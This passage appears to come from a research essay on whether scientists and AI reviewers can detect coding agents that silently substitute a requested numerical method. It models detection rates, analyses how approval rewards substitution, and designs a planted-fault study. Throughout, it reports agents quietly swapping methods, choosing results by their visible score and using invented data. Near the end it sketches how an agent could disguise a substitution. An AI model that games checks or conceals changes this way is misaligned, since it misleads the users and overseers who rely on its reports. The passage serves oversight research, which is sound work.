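A test harness, the code that runs a program's tests and scores the results, can itself contain errors that make its accuracy figures wrong. HelixForge, a project in the collection by Li and colleagues, inserts artificial mutations into DNA data. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* reports that in one test it ran 59.6 times as fast as the tool it replaced, with less than half the average error in how common each mutation was. According to Agentpedia, a guide to coding agents, the project's validation harness contained errors that had to be found and corrected.

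Suppose a program like HelixForge counts DNA positions from 0 and its test harness counts from 1. The harness will check one position away from every mutation and fail a correct program. An agent trying to pass the test might then change the program so that it puts every mutation in the wrong place. If the program and the harness shared a counting mistake, the faulty program would pass.

Researchers who test reviewers also have this problem. Dong's auditor flagged 12 of 74 reports that were supposed to be sound. Dong read the objections and found that eight of these 12 apparent false alarms identified real defects in how Dong had constructed the reports.

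### Judging the reviewer's finding

The user still has to decide which warnings to believe. Suppose 10 of 100 projects contain a fault, and a reviewer performs at the overall rates that Luo and colleagues measured with logs and code. It will flag about 8 of the faulty projects and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so roughly three in four warnings will be false. A user who can't tell the true warnings from the false ones may start to ignore them all, or may ask the agent to change 27 projects that were already right.

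An AI reviewer doesn't necessarily improve people's judgements. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) reports that people working with AI did no better than people working without it at assessing whether quantitative social science could be reproduced. In the debate experiments, a critic helped most when the judge checked its claims.

Sometimes people have to look at everything. In another software project that Agentpedia describes, agents kept accepting defective plots, so the team inspected more than 900 images by hand.

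A specific finding is easier to judge than a general verdict. A physicist who has never studied time-stepping can do little to check the claim that "the numerical method is unreliable." If told that "line 41 sets θ to 1, but Crank–Nicolson requires 0.5," the same physicist can read the line, look up the formula in a textbook, change the 1 to 0.5, and repeat the step-halving test.

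## What does the comparison predict about detecting a substituted method?

A weak supervisor can only reject what a check exposes. If users of scientific code resemble weak supervisors, the number of substituted methods they accept should depend on how well their checks distinguish substituted results from sound ones. A small model with illustrative rates shows how strong this dependence could be.

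Suppose 600 researchers each ask a coding agent for a named method, and in 100 cases the agent silently uses another. The substituted share, s, is then 1/6, about the rate at which Yu and colleagues recorded failures of the core method. If every researcher applies a check with miss rate m and false-alarm rate f, the substituted share among accepted results is

sm / (sm + (1 − s)(1 − f))

The numerator is the substituted results that get through, and the denominator adds the sound results that the check accepts.

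| | Looking at the output | Reading the code and run record |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate, m | 0.9 | 0.25 |
| False-alarm rate, f | 0.05 | 0.2 |
| Substituted results accepted | 90 of 100 | 25 of 100 |
| Sound results accepted | 475 of 500 | 400 of 500 |
| Substituted share of accepted results | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| False share of alarms | 71% | 57% |

With no check, the substituted share would be 16.7%, so looking at the output barely helps. Reading the code cuts that share by almost two thirds, but 100 of the 175 alarms are false, and someone has to investigate every alarm. Zhong and colleagues measured miss and false-alarm rates of roughly this size in checks that coding agents wrote.

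Researchers who distrust their plots could reject more of them, but they would gain little. Signal detection theory separates how different sound and faulty work look to a checker from how much doubt the checker needs before rejecting something. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) uses the standard measure of that difference:

d′ = z(1 − f) + z(1 − m)

Here z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.95) is 1.645. Looking at the output gives a d′ of 0.36, and reading the code gives 1.52. If the people who look at the output become suspicious enough to reject 20% of sound results, their d′ stays at 0.36, their miss rate falls only to 68%, and 14.6% of the results they accept still come from a substituted method.

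Extra suspicion helps more when the evidence is better. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a tool that looks for programming tasks whose instructions contradict their tests. Using GPT-5.6 Sol, the tool caught 57% of such tasks and wrongly flagged 6% of sound ones. Treating inconclusive verdicts as alarms would raise the share caught to about 92%, but would also hold back about 24% of sound tasks.

### When approval rewards substitution

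The miss rate can also affect what an agent learns. Suppose a company rewards an agent whenever a user accepts its work, as in the approval training that Wen and colleagues studied. The requested method runs successfully with probability q, a substitute always runs, and a failed run earns nothing. An agent that sticks to the requested method wins approval with probability q(1 − f), and one that substitutes wins it with probability m. Training therefore favours substitution when

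m > q(1 − f)

With q = 0.6, substitution is the better strategy if users look only at the output (0.9 against 0.57), but not if they read the code (0.25 against 0.48).

An agent can also try the requested method first and substitute another only if it fails. Its probability of approval is then q(1 − f) + (1 − q)m, which is 0.93 when users look at the output and 0.58 when they read the code. In both cases, approval is more likely than if the agent honestly reported the failure, so better checks reduce the incentive to substitute but don't remove it.

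The model leaves out rewards for honest reports of failure, which could remove the incentive to substitute a method. If such a report earns r, where 1 is full approval, an agent whose method has failed does better to admit it whenever r is greater than m. Users who look only at the output would have to reward "the solver didn't converge" at more than 0.9, almost as highly as a finished plot, while users who read the code would have to reward it at more than 0.25. The model also leaves out penalties for discovered substitutions, and users who would accept a different method if the agent told them about it.

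*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) reports behaviour that fits this account. Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve problems in Brainfuck, a language with only eight commands. When a textbook algorithm needed an operation that the agent hadn't built, the agent rewrote the algorithm without saying so instead of building the operation. This didn't lower its score, because hidden tests of the output determined the score.

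Luo and colleagues found a similar pressure in the AI Scientist v2, which chooses one of five candidate projects to develop or report. They altered the results so that the project with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The system then chose that project 49% of the time, up from 0% before the change. The pressure here came from selection rather than training, but both reward whatever looks best on the visible measure. Luo and colleagues also attribute the runs that used smaller or invented datasets to feedback that favours expedient solutions, though they didn't test this explanation.

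### Two ways for a check to fail

A miss rate of 25% could mean that the check lets a quarter of substitutions through, or that people perform a perfect check wrongly a quarter of the time. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, treat these two sources of error separately. In theoretical computer science, an interactive proof is a procedure in which a powerful but untrusted "prover" tries to convince a much weaker "verifier" that a claim is true. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) also applies such proofs to supervising AI, with the goal of an efficient version that doesn't assume any prover is truthful.

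In Zhang and colleagues' version, the prover is an AI system and the verifier is a person:

1. The person fixes one claim, such as "this matrix is the product of those two".
2. In each round, the person chooses a check, and the AI supplies the details needed for it.
3. The person performs the check and rejects the claim if it fails.
4. Each pass adds evidence. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches a preset level, and rejects it if the rounds run out first.

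Let b be the highest chance that a correctly performed check passes a false claim, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. To be sure of catching a false claim, the person has to perform the check correctly and the check has to expose the fault. The probability of both is at least c(1 − b), so a false claim passes the round with probability at most

1 − c(1 − b)

Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting limit on false acceptance holds no matter how the AI adapts its answers. For Freivalds' check of a matrix product, b is 1/2. If c is 0.9, a wrong product has at most a 55% chance of passing one round and at most a 2.8% chance of passing six.

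But each additional round also adds a chance of rejecting a true claim. Even if the AI always answers well, the guaranteed chance that the person performs all six checks correctly is only 0.9⁶, or 53%. If c is 0.99, that figure rises to 94%. A review therefore needs enough rounds to stop false claims, but too many can make it reject true ones.

The same mathematics shows that random sampling is a poor way to find one bad line. Zhang and colleagues consider a conference schedule with 100 requirements, where a bad schedule might break only one. Someone who checks one requirement at random each time, with 90% accuracy, needs 332 checks to bring the risk of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Going through the whole list once would be much quicker. For a 1,000-line program with one wrong line, reaching the same risk level by random sampling would take more than 3,300 checks.

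For the rod, a better check is to find and read the line that sets θ. A correct reading always exposes backward Euler, so b is 0 and the check's reliability depends only on c. For the claim that the program uses Crank–Nicolson, halving the time step has a b of 1, because another second-order method would always pass.

The guarantee covers one review of one fixed claim. If an agent keeps revising a faulty program until the user accepts it, a 5% risk of wrong acceptance per review grows to about 40% over ten independent reviews. Zhang and colleagues did not test human reviewers, so the values of c in their examples are assumptions.

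### Five predictions

The comparison with weak supervisors leads to five predictions. No experiment appears to have tested them directly on scientists, so the scores are based on related evidence.

| Prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Detection depends more on knowing the method than on general skill | Supported for AI reviewers, untested for scientists |
| Reviewing the output misses most substitutions that leave it plausible | Supported, but partly true by definition |
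| Seeing the code and run record helps | Supported for AI reviewers, untested for scientists |
| A persuasive explanation from the same agent helps little | Weakly supported, but the usual reason for expecting it is contradicted |
| As agents improve, the remaining faults are harder to see | Supported for one kind of simulation, otherwise untested |

### Knowing the method

A physicist who has never studied time-stepping will have a low c for the line that sets θ, even if they program well. If that is typical, specific knowledge should matter more than general skill.

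The best evidence comes from AI reviewers with the same general ability but different instructions. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to review 72 student projects that fitted models to time series. One reviewer had a 13-item checklist for this kind of analysis. Across one semester's 16 projects, the reviewer with the checklist objected about 13 times that students hadn't compared their model with a simpler standard one, while the reviewer without it never raised this.

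The checklist didn't make the reviewer better at everything. With it, the reviewer raised 36.3% of the problems that human reviewers had found, compared with 32.3% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The reviewer was better at finding errors in the code without the checklist. Knowing what to look for may partly shift a reviewer's attention from some problems to others, rather than make the whole review more thorough.

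*The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) found a larger effect in nine AI monitors that looked for leaks of private data. Telling the monitors what to check raised their average accuracy from 58.9% to 83.8% (chance is 50%). More capable monitors did not clearly do better, but a test of nine models could detect only a large difference.

A reviewer that lacks the necessary knowledge can even do harm. In one of Zhang and colleagues' simulations, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On graduate-level science questions, Haiku accepted 15% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. On 513 harder questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and only 25% of the right ones. As a result, 85% of the answers it accepted on the harder questions were wrong, compared with 81% of all Sonnet's answers to them. *Trust but Verify* (2026) attributes this kind of failure to missing domain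 knowledge. The models were the same in both tests, but the harder questions may have required more reasoning as well as more knowledge.

There is less evidence about people, and it is less clear. O'Brien and colleagues found that programming experience didn't predict how researchers checked their code, but they didn't measure who caught errors. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), most business users judging an AI's data analysis didn't notice that it had ignored the seasons when looking for peak sales. Seasonality is basic knowledge in marketing, so people can know a relevant fact and still not apply it.

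Any advantage that experts turn out to have may instead come from writing fuller requests and so receiving fewer unwanted methods, which would lower s and leave m unchanged. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) traces many persistent differences between agents' results and a published study to missing instructions. In one survey, for example, the number 999,996 in the income column meant "no answer", and the published study didn't explain how to handle it. A fair test would have to give experts and non-experts the same finished programs.

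### Reviewing only the output

This prediction is close to circular, because a substitution that leaves the results plausible is almost by definition one that a reader won't notice by looking at the results. To avoid the circularity, someone has to decide in advance what counts as plausible.

Luo and colleagues in effect did this by mislabelling test data so that an honest program could score no more than about 70% or 80%. Of the seven runs that used partial or invented data, four scored 97% or more. The other three scored 66.0% and 71.0% against a limit of 70%, and 80.3% against a limit of 80%. Someone who knew the limits could have caught the first four from the score alone, but the other three scores looked normal.

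Visible symptoms can also lead a user to the wrong fault. The first HART rewrite described by Li and colleagues ran 3.6 times slower than the original because one routine rebuilt a large matrix at every step. The slowness might have made a user suspicious, but fixing the routine would have left a fast program that still used the wrong shrinkage rule.

*Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes using Claude Code to help add a published model of tritium release to an existing program. It reaches a similar conclusion, that such work still needs a reviewer who can recognise code that is physically plausible but wrong.

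The rival explanation is that the output does contain a signal and users don't look for it. A bound in Xu's paper helps to separate the two. Let D measure how much the outputs of the two methods differ, from 0 if they have the same distribution to 1 if they never overlap. For anyone who sees only those outputs,

m + f ≥ 1 − D

If D is 0.05, no checker can do better than a miss rate of 0.9 with a false-alarm rate of 0.05. If D is close to 1, the same rates mean that the checker made poor use of good evidence. D is near 0 for a single plot when the user doesn't know the rod's true temperatures, but near 1 for three runs with different time steps, provided the user knows what ratio to expect. So the prediction holds for people who look at a result, but not for those who design a test around the method.

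### Seeing the code and the run record

Giving Luo and colleagues' AI classifier code and logs cut its miss rate by more than half, which is the most direct evidence for any of the five predictions. The reviewers in *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* could also run the students' code. One reviewer found programs that used the wrong time-stepping function, which added spurious small steps, and a disease model that counted recoveries instead of new infections. All of these programs ran without an error.

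About five students had reviewed each project with access to the same code and hadn't raised these points, so access alone isn't enough.

The code may also be insufficient without a record of the run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that an agent that reproduced a published number and one that only wrote plausible code can leave the same files. Of the systems it surveyed, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the random seeds and execution traces that would show what ran.

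Instructions may instead explain much of the gain for Luo and colleagues' classifier. It received detailed rules for the particular fault it had to find, so it never had to search a project for an unknown problem. Xu's experiments suggest that evidence and instructions both matter. Monitors that had the correct value but no rule for comparing it with the reply averaged 68.2%, while those with both scored 100%. Scientists who don't know what to look for may gain much less than the classifier did.

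### Explanations from the same agent

Zhang and colleagues don't count an explanation as evidence until the person has checked something in it. It can still show the person where to look.

People often worry that a confident explanation will make a reviewer accept bad work. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five AI reviewers. In each of 19 tasks, an assistant recommended a restaurant that met either all of the user's criteria or all but one. When a criterion was unmet, a visible customer review always revealed it. The researchers varied the assistant's account of its own work, from no account to a detailed one in which the assistant falsely claimed to have verified the unmet criterion.

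The reviewers caught at least 99% of the faults, regardless of what the account contained. But more detailed accounts made some reviewers reject good recommendations. The most susceptible model's false alarm rate rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates for the two Claude models barely changed. Labelling each customer review with its restaurant's name reduced the false alarms but didn't eliminate them.

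This supports the prediction only weakly. The reviewers already caught almost everything, so an explanation could hardly help. The evidence was also easy to see, whereas a substituted method may be one line in a large project. And the accounts came from templates, so they were probably less persuasive than an agent's own explanation.

Zhang and colleagues used model-written explanations. They told Sonnet 4.6 to defend wrong answers to 198 science questions, and Haiku 4.5, acting as the judge, accepted 12 of them. It accepted 18 when the instructions also told Sonnet that its judge was a smaller model and that it should keep its defence convincing, but the difference could be due to chance. Both experiments count against the idea that AI reviewers are easily persuaded, at least when they can check the evidence or know the subject.

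The rival hypothesis is that the type of explanation matters more than who gives it. A user can't check an agent's claim that "I carefully verified the solver", but can check "line 41 sets θ to 1" in a minute, even though the same agent wrote the program. No study in this group compared the two.

### What remains as agents improve

Better agents make fewer crude mistakes, and users send back work when they notice a fault, so the faults that remain should be harder to see. *OSWorld-Science* (2026) found some evidence of this when agents used OpenFOAM, a program that simulates fluids. Each task required a simulation on two grids. In 40 failed runs, any user would have noticed the fault, because the agent never started the solver on at least one grid or the solver stopped with an error before its first step.

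Four of the strongest models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had no failures of this kind. All eight of their failures came after the solver had run on both grids. Some late failures are still easy to see, such as a result the agent never exported, but others are not. In 20 runs across all the models, the agent solved a different problem from the one it was given, and in eight of these, changing one word or line made the answer correct.

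AI reviewers may also become less useful for catching such faults. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites two studies from 2025 in which more capable models made more similar errors. A reviewer would then be more likely to miss the same faults as the agent it reviews.

One rival explanation is that the remaining faults are rarer, not more subtle. In *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), the smallest model did irreversible damage on seven tasks, while each of the four most capable models did so on only one. On its one task, the most capable model did no damage in most runs, so an audit of a single run would miss the problem 84% of the time. An auditor would need to check 18 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the damage, but would recognise it on sight.

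Errors may also become harder to catch because people give better agents harder work. Bowkis and colleagues consider many current errors relatively easy to catch, but expect this to change, partly because agents will take on tasks that are harder to verify. To separate this effect from changes in the agents themselves, researchers would have to give old and new agents the same tasks and show the failures to the same reviewers.

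Users may be better off even if the remaining faults are harder to see. Suppose a new agent substitutes a method in one case in 50, down from one in six, but users miss 95% of substitutions, up from 50%. If users wrongly reject 5% of correct results in both cases, the share of accepted results that contain a substitution falls from 9.5% to 2.0%.

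## Would scientific code make a good test bed for oversight methods?

An experiment that tested the five predictions on scientists would need the same three things as any other oversight experiment:

- a task that the supervisor can't check unaided
- a truth that the experimenter knows and the supervisor doesn't
- faults like those that occur in practice.

Multiple-choice questions can supply the first two, but picking the wrong one of four options is very different from a coding agent's mistake. Agents' real mistakes supply the third, but often nobody knows the correct answer.

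Scientific code can supply all three if the experimenter starts with a problem that has a reference implementation and hides the reference from the participants. For the rod, the experimenter would keep a trusted solver's temperatures and know the value of θ. Changing θ from 0.5 to 1 plants a substitution and gives two programs that differ only in that number. If participants reject one version clearly more often than the other, the change of method must be the reason.

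### What researchers have already built

*AInsteinBench* (2025) could supply the tasks. It contains 244 programming tasks from six widely used scientific projects, in fields such as quantum chemistry and molecular dynamics. For some tasks, it removes a module from the Einstein Toolkit, which runs simulations based on general relativity, and asks agents to rebuild the module from the documentation and the remaining code. It then tests the new module by running simulations and comparing their output with stored reference results. An experimenter could hide the original module and the stored results from participants.

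The agents' failures also look suitable for testing oversight methods. In one example, the code mishandled a limiting case and left out absolute-value signs, and correcting two lines made the simulation accurate. But the tests are imperfect. Some accepted scientifically invalid code, and one rejected valid solutions because it capped the number of iterations too strictly. Experts revised many of the tests, but the developers say they can't rule out such errors.

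These tests also don't record which method a program uses. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) recorded this for web software in *Precedent or Intent?*. They asked coding agents to add a feature that could work in either of two ways, such as returning an ID as a number or as text. Hidden tests accepted both, and a separate classifier identified from the code which one the agent had chosen.

In one experiment, all the existing code used the opposite choice from the one the researchers wanted. When the instructions included a code example of the desired choice, agents delivered working code that used it in 38 of 60 runs. A written rule that took priority over the existing code raised this to 59 of 60. Of the experiment's 240 runs, 238 passed the hidden tests, so the tests alone would have revealed almost none of the difference.

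For the rod, the tests could accept any temperatures within 5% of the reference, and the classifier could read θ. The same numerical method can be coded in many ways, so a numerical analyst should check the classifier's classifications.

The experimenter also needs to know why a participant rejected a program. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) collects long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban, with expert notes on the errors in most of the flawed ones. Experimenters can use the notes to check whether a judge who rejects a solution has found the actual error.

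A judge can recognize that an argument is flawed and still often fail to identify the flaw. In one programming dataset, AI models judged arguments about whether a program was correct. The best model distinguished sound arguments from flawed ones with an F1 score of 0.97, but it correctly explained what was wrong with only 77% of the flawed ones. When an argument reached the right verdict for the wrong reason, the best model identified the flaw 40% of the time and human experts 26% of the time. Experts often disagreed about these arguments, so some of the apparent failures may be differences in wording or emphasis.

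A judge that rejects nearly everything will catch most faults without understanding them. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had 12 AI models review code that describes digital circuits. One model, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of the faulty designs but gave the real reason for only 41%.

The 65 planted defects in Zhou (2026), *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research*, are the closest thing to a finished test bed for scientific code. When the strictest AI reviewer rejected a defective change, it named the planted defect 44 of 46 times. It also caught all ten hidden limits, such as a plausible fixed constant, which resembles the fault in the HART rewrite. Its many false alarms may be less serious than they look, because most of the objections that this family of models raised to supposedly sound changes pointed to real weaknesses in the tests or code.

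All of Zhou's reviewers were AI models. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) compared AI models with people on planted bugs, and the models caught many more. Some of the people lacked the subject knowledge the tasks required, so it would help to recruit participants according to what they know.

### A possible study

The study would use 24 small scientific programs, each with a written request that names a method. Each program would have a faithful version and a substituted version, and both would run and give plausible results.

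The participants would be 60 experts in the methods, 60 subject experts without numerical training and 60 novices in both. Researchers would recruit them by background and test their knowledge only after the reviews, because questions about time-stepping beforehand would hint at what to look for. A third of each group would get each kind of evidence:

1. the output, with the option to rerun the program on other inputs
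2. the output and the code
3. the output, the code and comments from an AI reviewer.

Each participant would see only one kind of evidence. Otherwise, someone who read an AI reviewer's comment about a swapped solver in one program could learn to look for swaps in the next.

Everyone would review 12 of the 24 programs, two of them in the substituted version. For each, they would say whether they would use the result in a paper and, if not, what was wrong. At 20 minutes per program, this would take each person four hours.

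The researchers would measure the miss rate, the false-alarm rate, the time spent and how often reviewers named the fault correctly. Suppose 20 people review the backward Euler program. Twelve reject it, but only five mention the time-stepping method. The miss rate is 40%, but only 25% of the reviewers found the fault. The other seven who rejected the program might have rejected the Crank–Nicolson version too.

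A check that catches every substitution may still be no use to a working scientist if it takes two days per program. The researchers should separately record the time spent checking faithful programs, because false alarms waste the most time there.

Every participant should see the same comments from the AI reviewer, and some of those comments should be wrong. If the reviewer were always right, participants could get a perfect score by copying it. Including mistakes would let researchers see whether participants check the reviewer's claims, which seemed to matter in the debate experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

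This design would test three of the predictions: that knowledge of the method matters, that looking at the output misses most substitutions, and that seeing the code helps. Testing the other two would require explanations from the agent that wrote the code, and programs from older and newer agents.

With 20 people per combination of user and evidence, each combination would yield 40 reviews of substituted programs. A measured miss rate of 50% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 65%, even if all the reviews were independent. Samples of this size would be enough to detect a fall in the miss rate from 90% to 25%, but not from 50% to 40%.

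Reviews of the same program are not fully independent, because some faults are easier to see than others. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) describes a planted-defect study that ran three repeats on each of eight cases. The repeats didn't amount to 24 independent results, and the study had almost no chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Adding programs is therefore better than collecting more reviews of the same few.

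The experimenters' own labels also need checking. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) rechecked the labels on 90 agent-written code changes and corrected 11. Seven of the changes had failed a test only because it required a detail that the request didn't specify, such as the name of a helper function. They rechecked every label because rechecking just the ones a reviewer disputed could only have made the reviewer look better.

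### Participants who expect faults

People who know that an experimenter has planted faults will look harder than they would at work. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of instructions by asking developers to review code with two planted security flaws. Of those given no special instructions, 3% found one flaw and 21% found the other. Of those told to focus on security, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Adding a checklist made no clear further difference.

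The study of scientific code could use a similar control. The main groups would hear only that the research is about how scientists use AI-written programs, and would learn about the substitutions afterwards. Another 60 subject experts, split across the same three kinds of evidence, would hear at the start that some programs may not use the requested method.

Suppose people without the warning miss 80% of substitutions and reject 5% of faithful programs, which gives a d′ of 0.80. If people with the warning miss 60% but reject 15% of faithful programs, their d′ is 0.78, so the warning made them more suspicious but no better at telling substitutions from faithful programs. If they miss 60% and still reject only 5%, their d′ rises to 1.39, so the warning helped them look in the right place.

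Some participants will be suspicious even without a warning. In *Radiologists' Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, five radiologists in a laboratory recalled 18.5–34.0% of cases when they had no limit on recalls, compared with a clinical target of 10% in Australia for a first screening. They may have expected more abnormalities in a study, but they also lacked patient histories and knew their decisions would affect nobody. Researchers could ask participants at the end what they thought the study was about, and separately analyse the first substituted program each person saw.

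The share of substituted programs matters too. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people missed fewer positive cases but raised more false alarms as positive cases became more common. AI reviewers may also respond to the error rate. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested one that knew how often drafts contained errors. When the rate was 2%, it did no checking in three of four reviews. A study with half the programs faulty would probably make users look more careful than they are, so the design above uses one in six. Even that may be too many if newer agents rarely substitute methods.

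### Is a hidden reference like having none?

The extended 2025 version of *FindTheFlaws* warns that success on tasks made hard by withholding information may not carry over to harder real problems. A participant who could solve the task by opening one file isn't much like a supervisor facing a question nobody can answer.

This objection is weaker for method substitution than for most oversight tasks, because the evidence about the method is in the code and remains there when the reference is hidden. The subject expert is mostly limited by a real lack of skill in recognising that evidence.

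The choice of problems is a bigger concern. A problem usually has a reference because people have studied it for years, so textbooks describe the usual methods and an AI reviewer may have seen the reference in training. Shen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 tended to accept wrong code changes when it recalled the official fix. Experimenters can make a problem less familiar by giving the rod an unusual conductivity rule and computing a new reference. But they can't do much to imitate problems at the edge of a field, where even experts have little idea what to expect, so the study may underestimate how often people miss faults in new research.

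### Are planted faults like natural ones?

Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones. Mahmud compared real bugs, most of them written by language models, with planted ones in the same 42 circuit designs. The AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 planted ones. Mahmud suggests that a planted bug often changes one visible symbol, whereas a natural one is in code that a model generated to look right. A fault planted by changing θ from 0.5 to 1 could be too easy to find for the same reason.

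*When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026) found that when a student's first faulty program contained a planted bug, the next attempt succeeded 89.9% of the time, compared with 51.2% for natural bugs. But the researchers planted bugs only in programs that already worked, and they warn against attributing the difference to planting.

Planted faults can also be too hard to find. Experimenters may keep only substitutions that pass every test, whereas a substitution that occurs naturally may leave clues such as a failed import or an odd comment. Omissions can be especially hard to catch. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the seven that no AI system caught were all deletions. A missing term in the heat equation might be similarly hard to notice.

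A good reply is to collect natural substitutions instead of writing them. *BugPilot* (2025) asked a coding agent to add features to existing software and kept the bugs it introduced by accident. These were harder for other models to fix than bugs the agent had made on purpose. To collect method substitutions, researchers could ask an agent to use a solver from a library they have removed, then keep the runs in which it uses something else without saying so. The runs of Yu and colleagues suggest a rate of about four in 30, so collecting 24 substitutions would take about 180 runs.

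Nguyen's project may offer another natural example. The development history of CLAX-PT is public, so researchers may be able to recover the version with the constant α and pair it with the corrected one. Using both natural and planted faults would show whether people miss one kind more often than the other.

### What wouldn't carry over

A scientist can rerun a program with a shorter time step, but a company that follows an AI system's advice to enter a new market can't go back and try the alternative. The study could imitate part of this difficulty by giving some participants only a finished plot and no way to rerun the program. Many large simulations are already impractical to rerun because a single run takes days on a supercomputer.

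But experts may still disagree about business advice years later, and there may be no hidden answer to grade anyone against. This test bed can't cover such cases, so its results should apply mainly to work whose correctness an expert could settle.

Results about careless substitution may not carry over to deliberate concealment either. An agent that replaced Crank–Nicolson because a solver failed has no reason to disguise θ, but one that wanted to hide the change could compute θ in another file, name the function "crank_nicolson" and write a convincing test. FindTheFlaws acknowledges a similar limitation, that a deceptive model's errors may differ from the ones it collected.

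Failures to catch substitutions should generalize better than successes. If scientists miss a careless substitution with the code in front of them, they will probably miss a well-hidden one too, but they might miss the well-hidden one even if they catch the careless one.

Researchers could add programs in which they told a model to hide the substitution, as Engels and colleagues did with faults in Python programs. The difference in miss rates between these programs and the others would show how much harder deliberate hiding makes the substitution to detect. That difference could still underestimate the danger, because a more capable agent might hide its changes much better.
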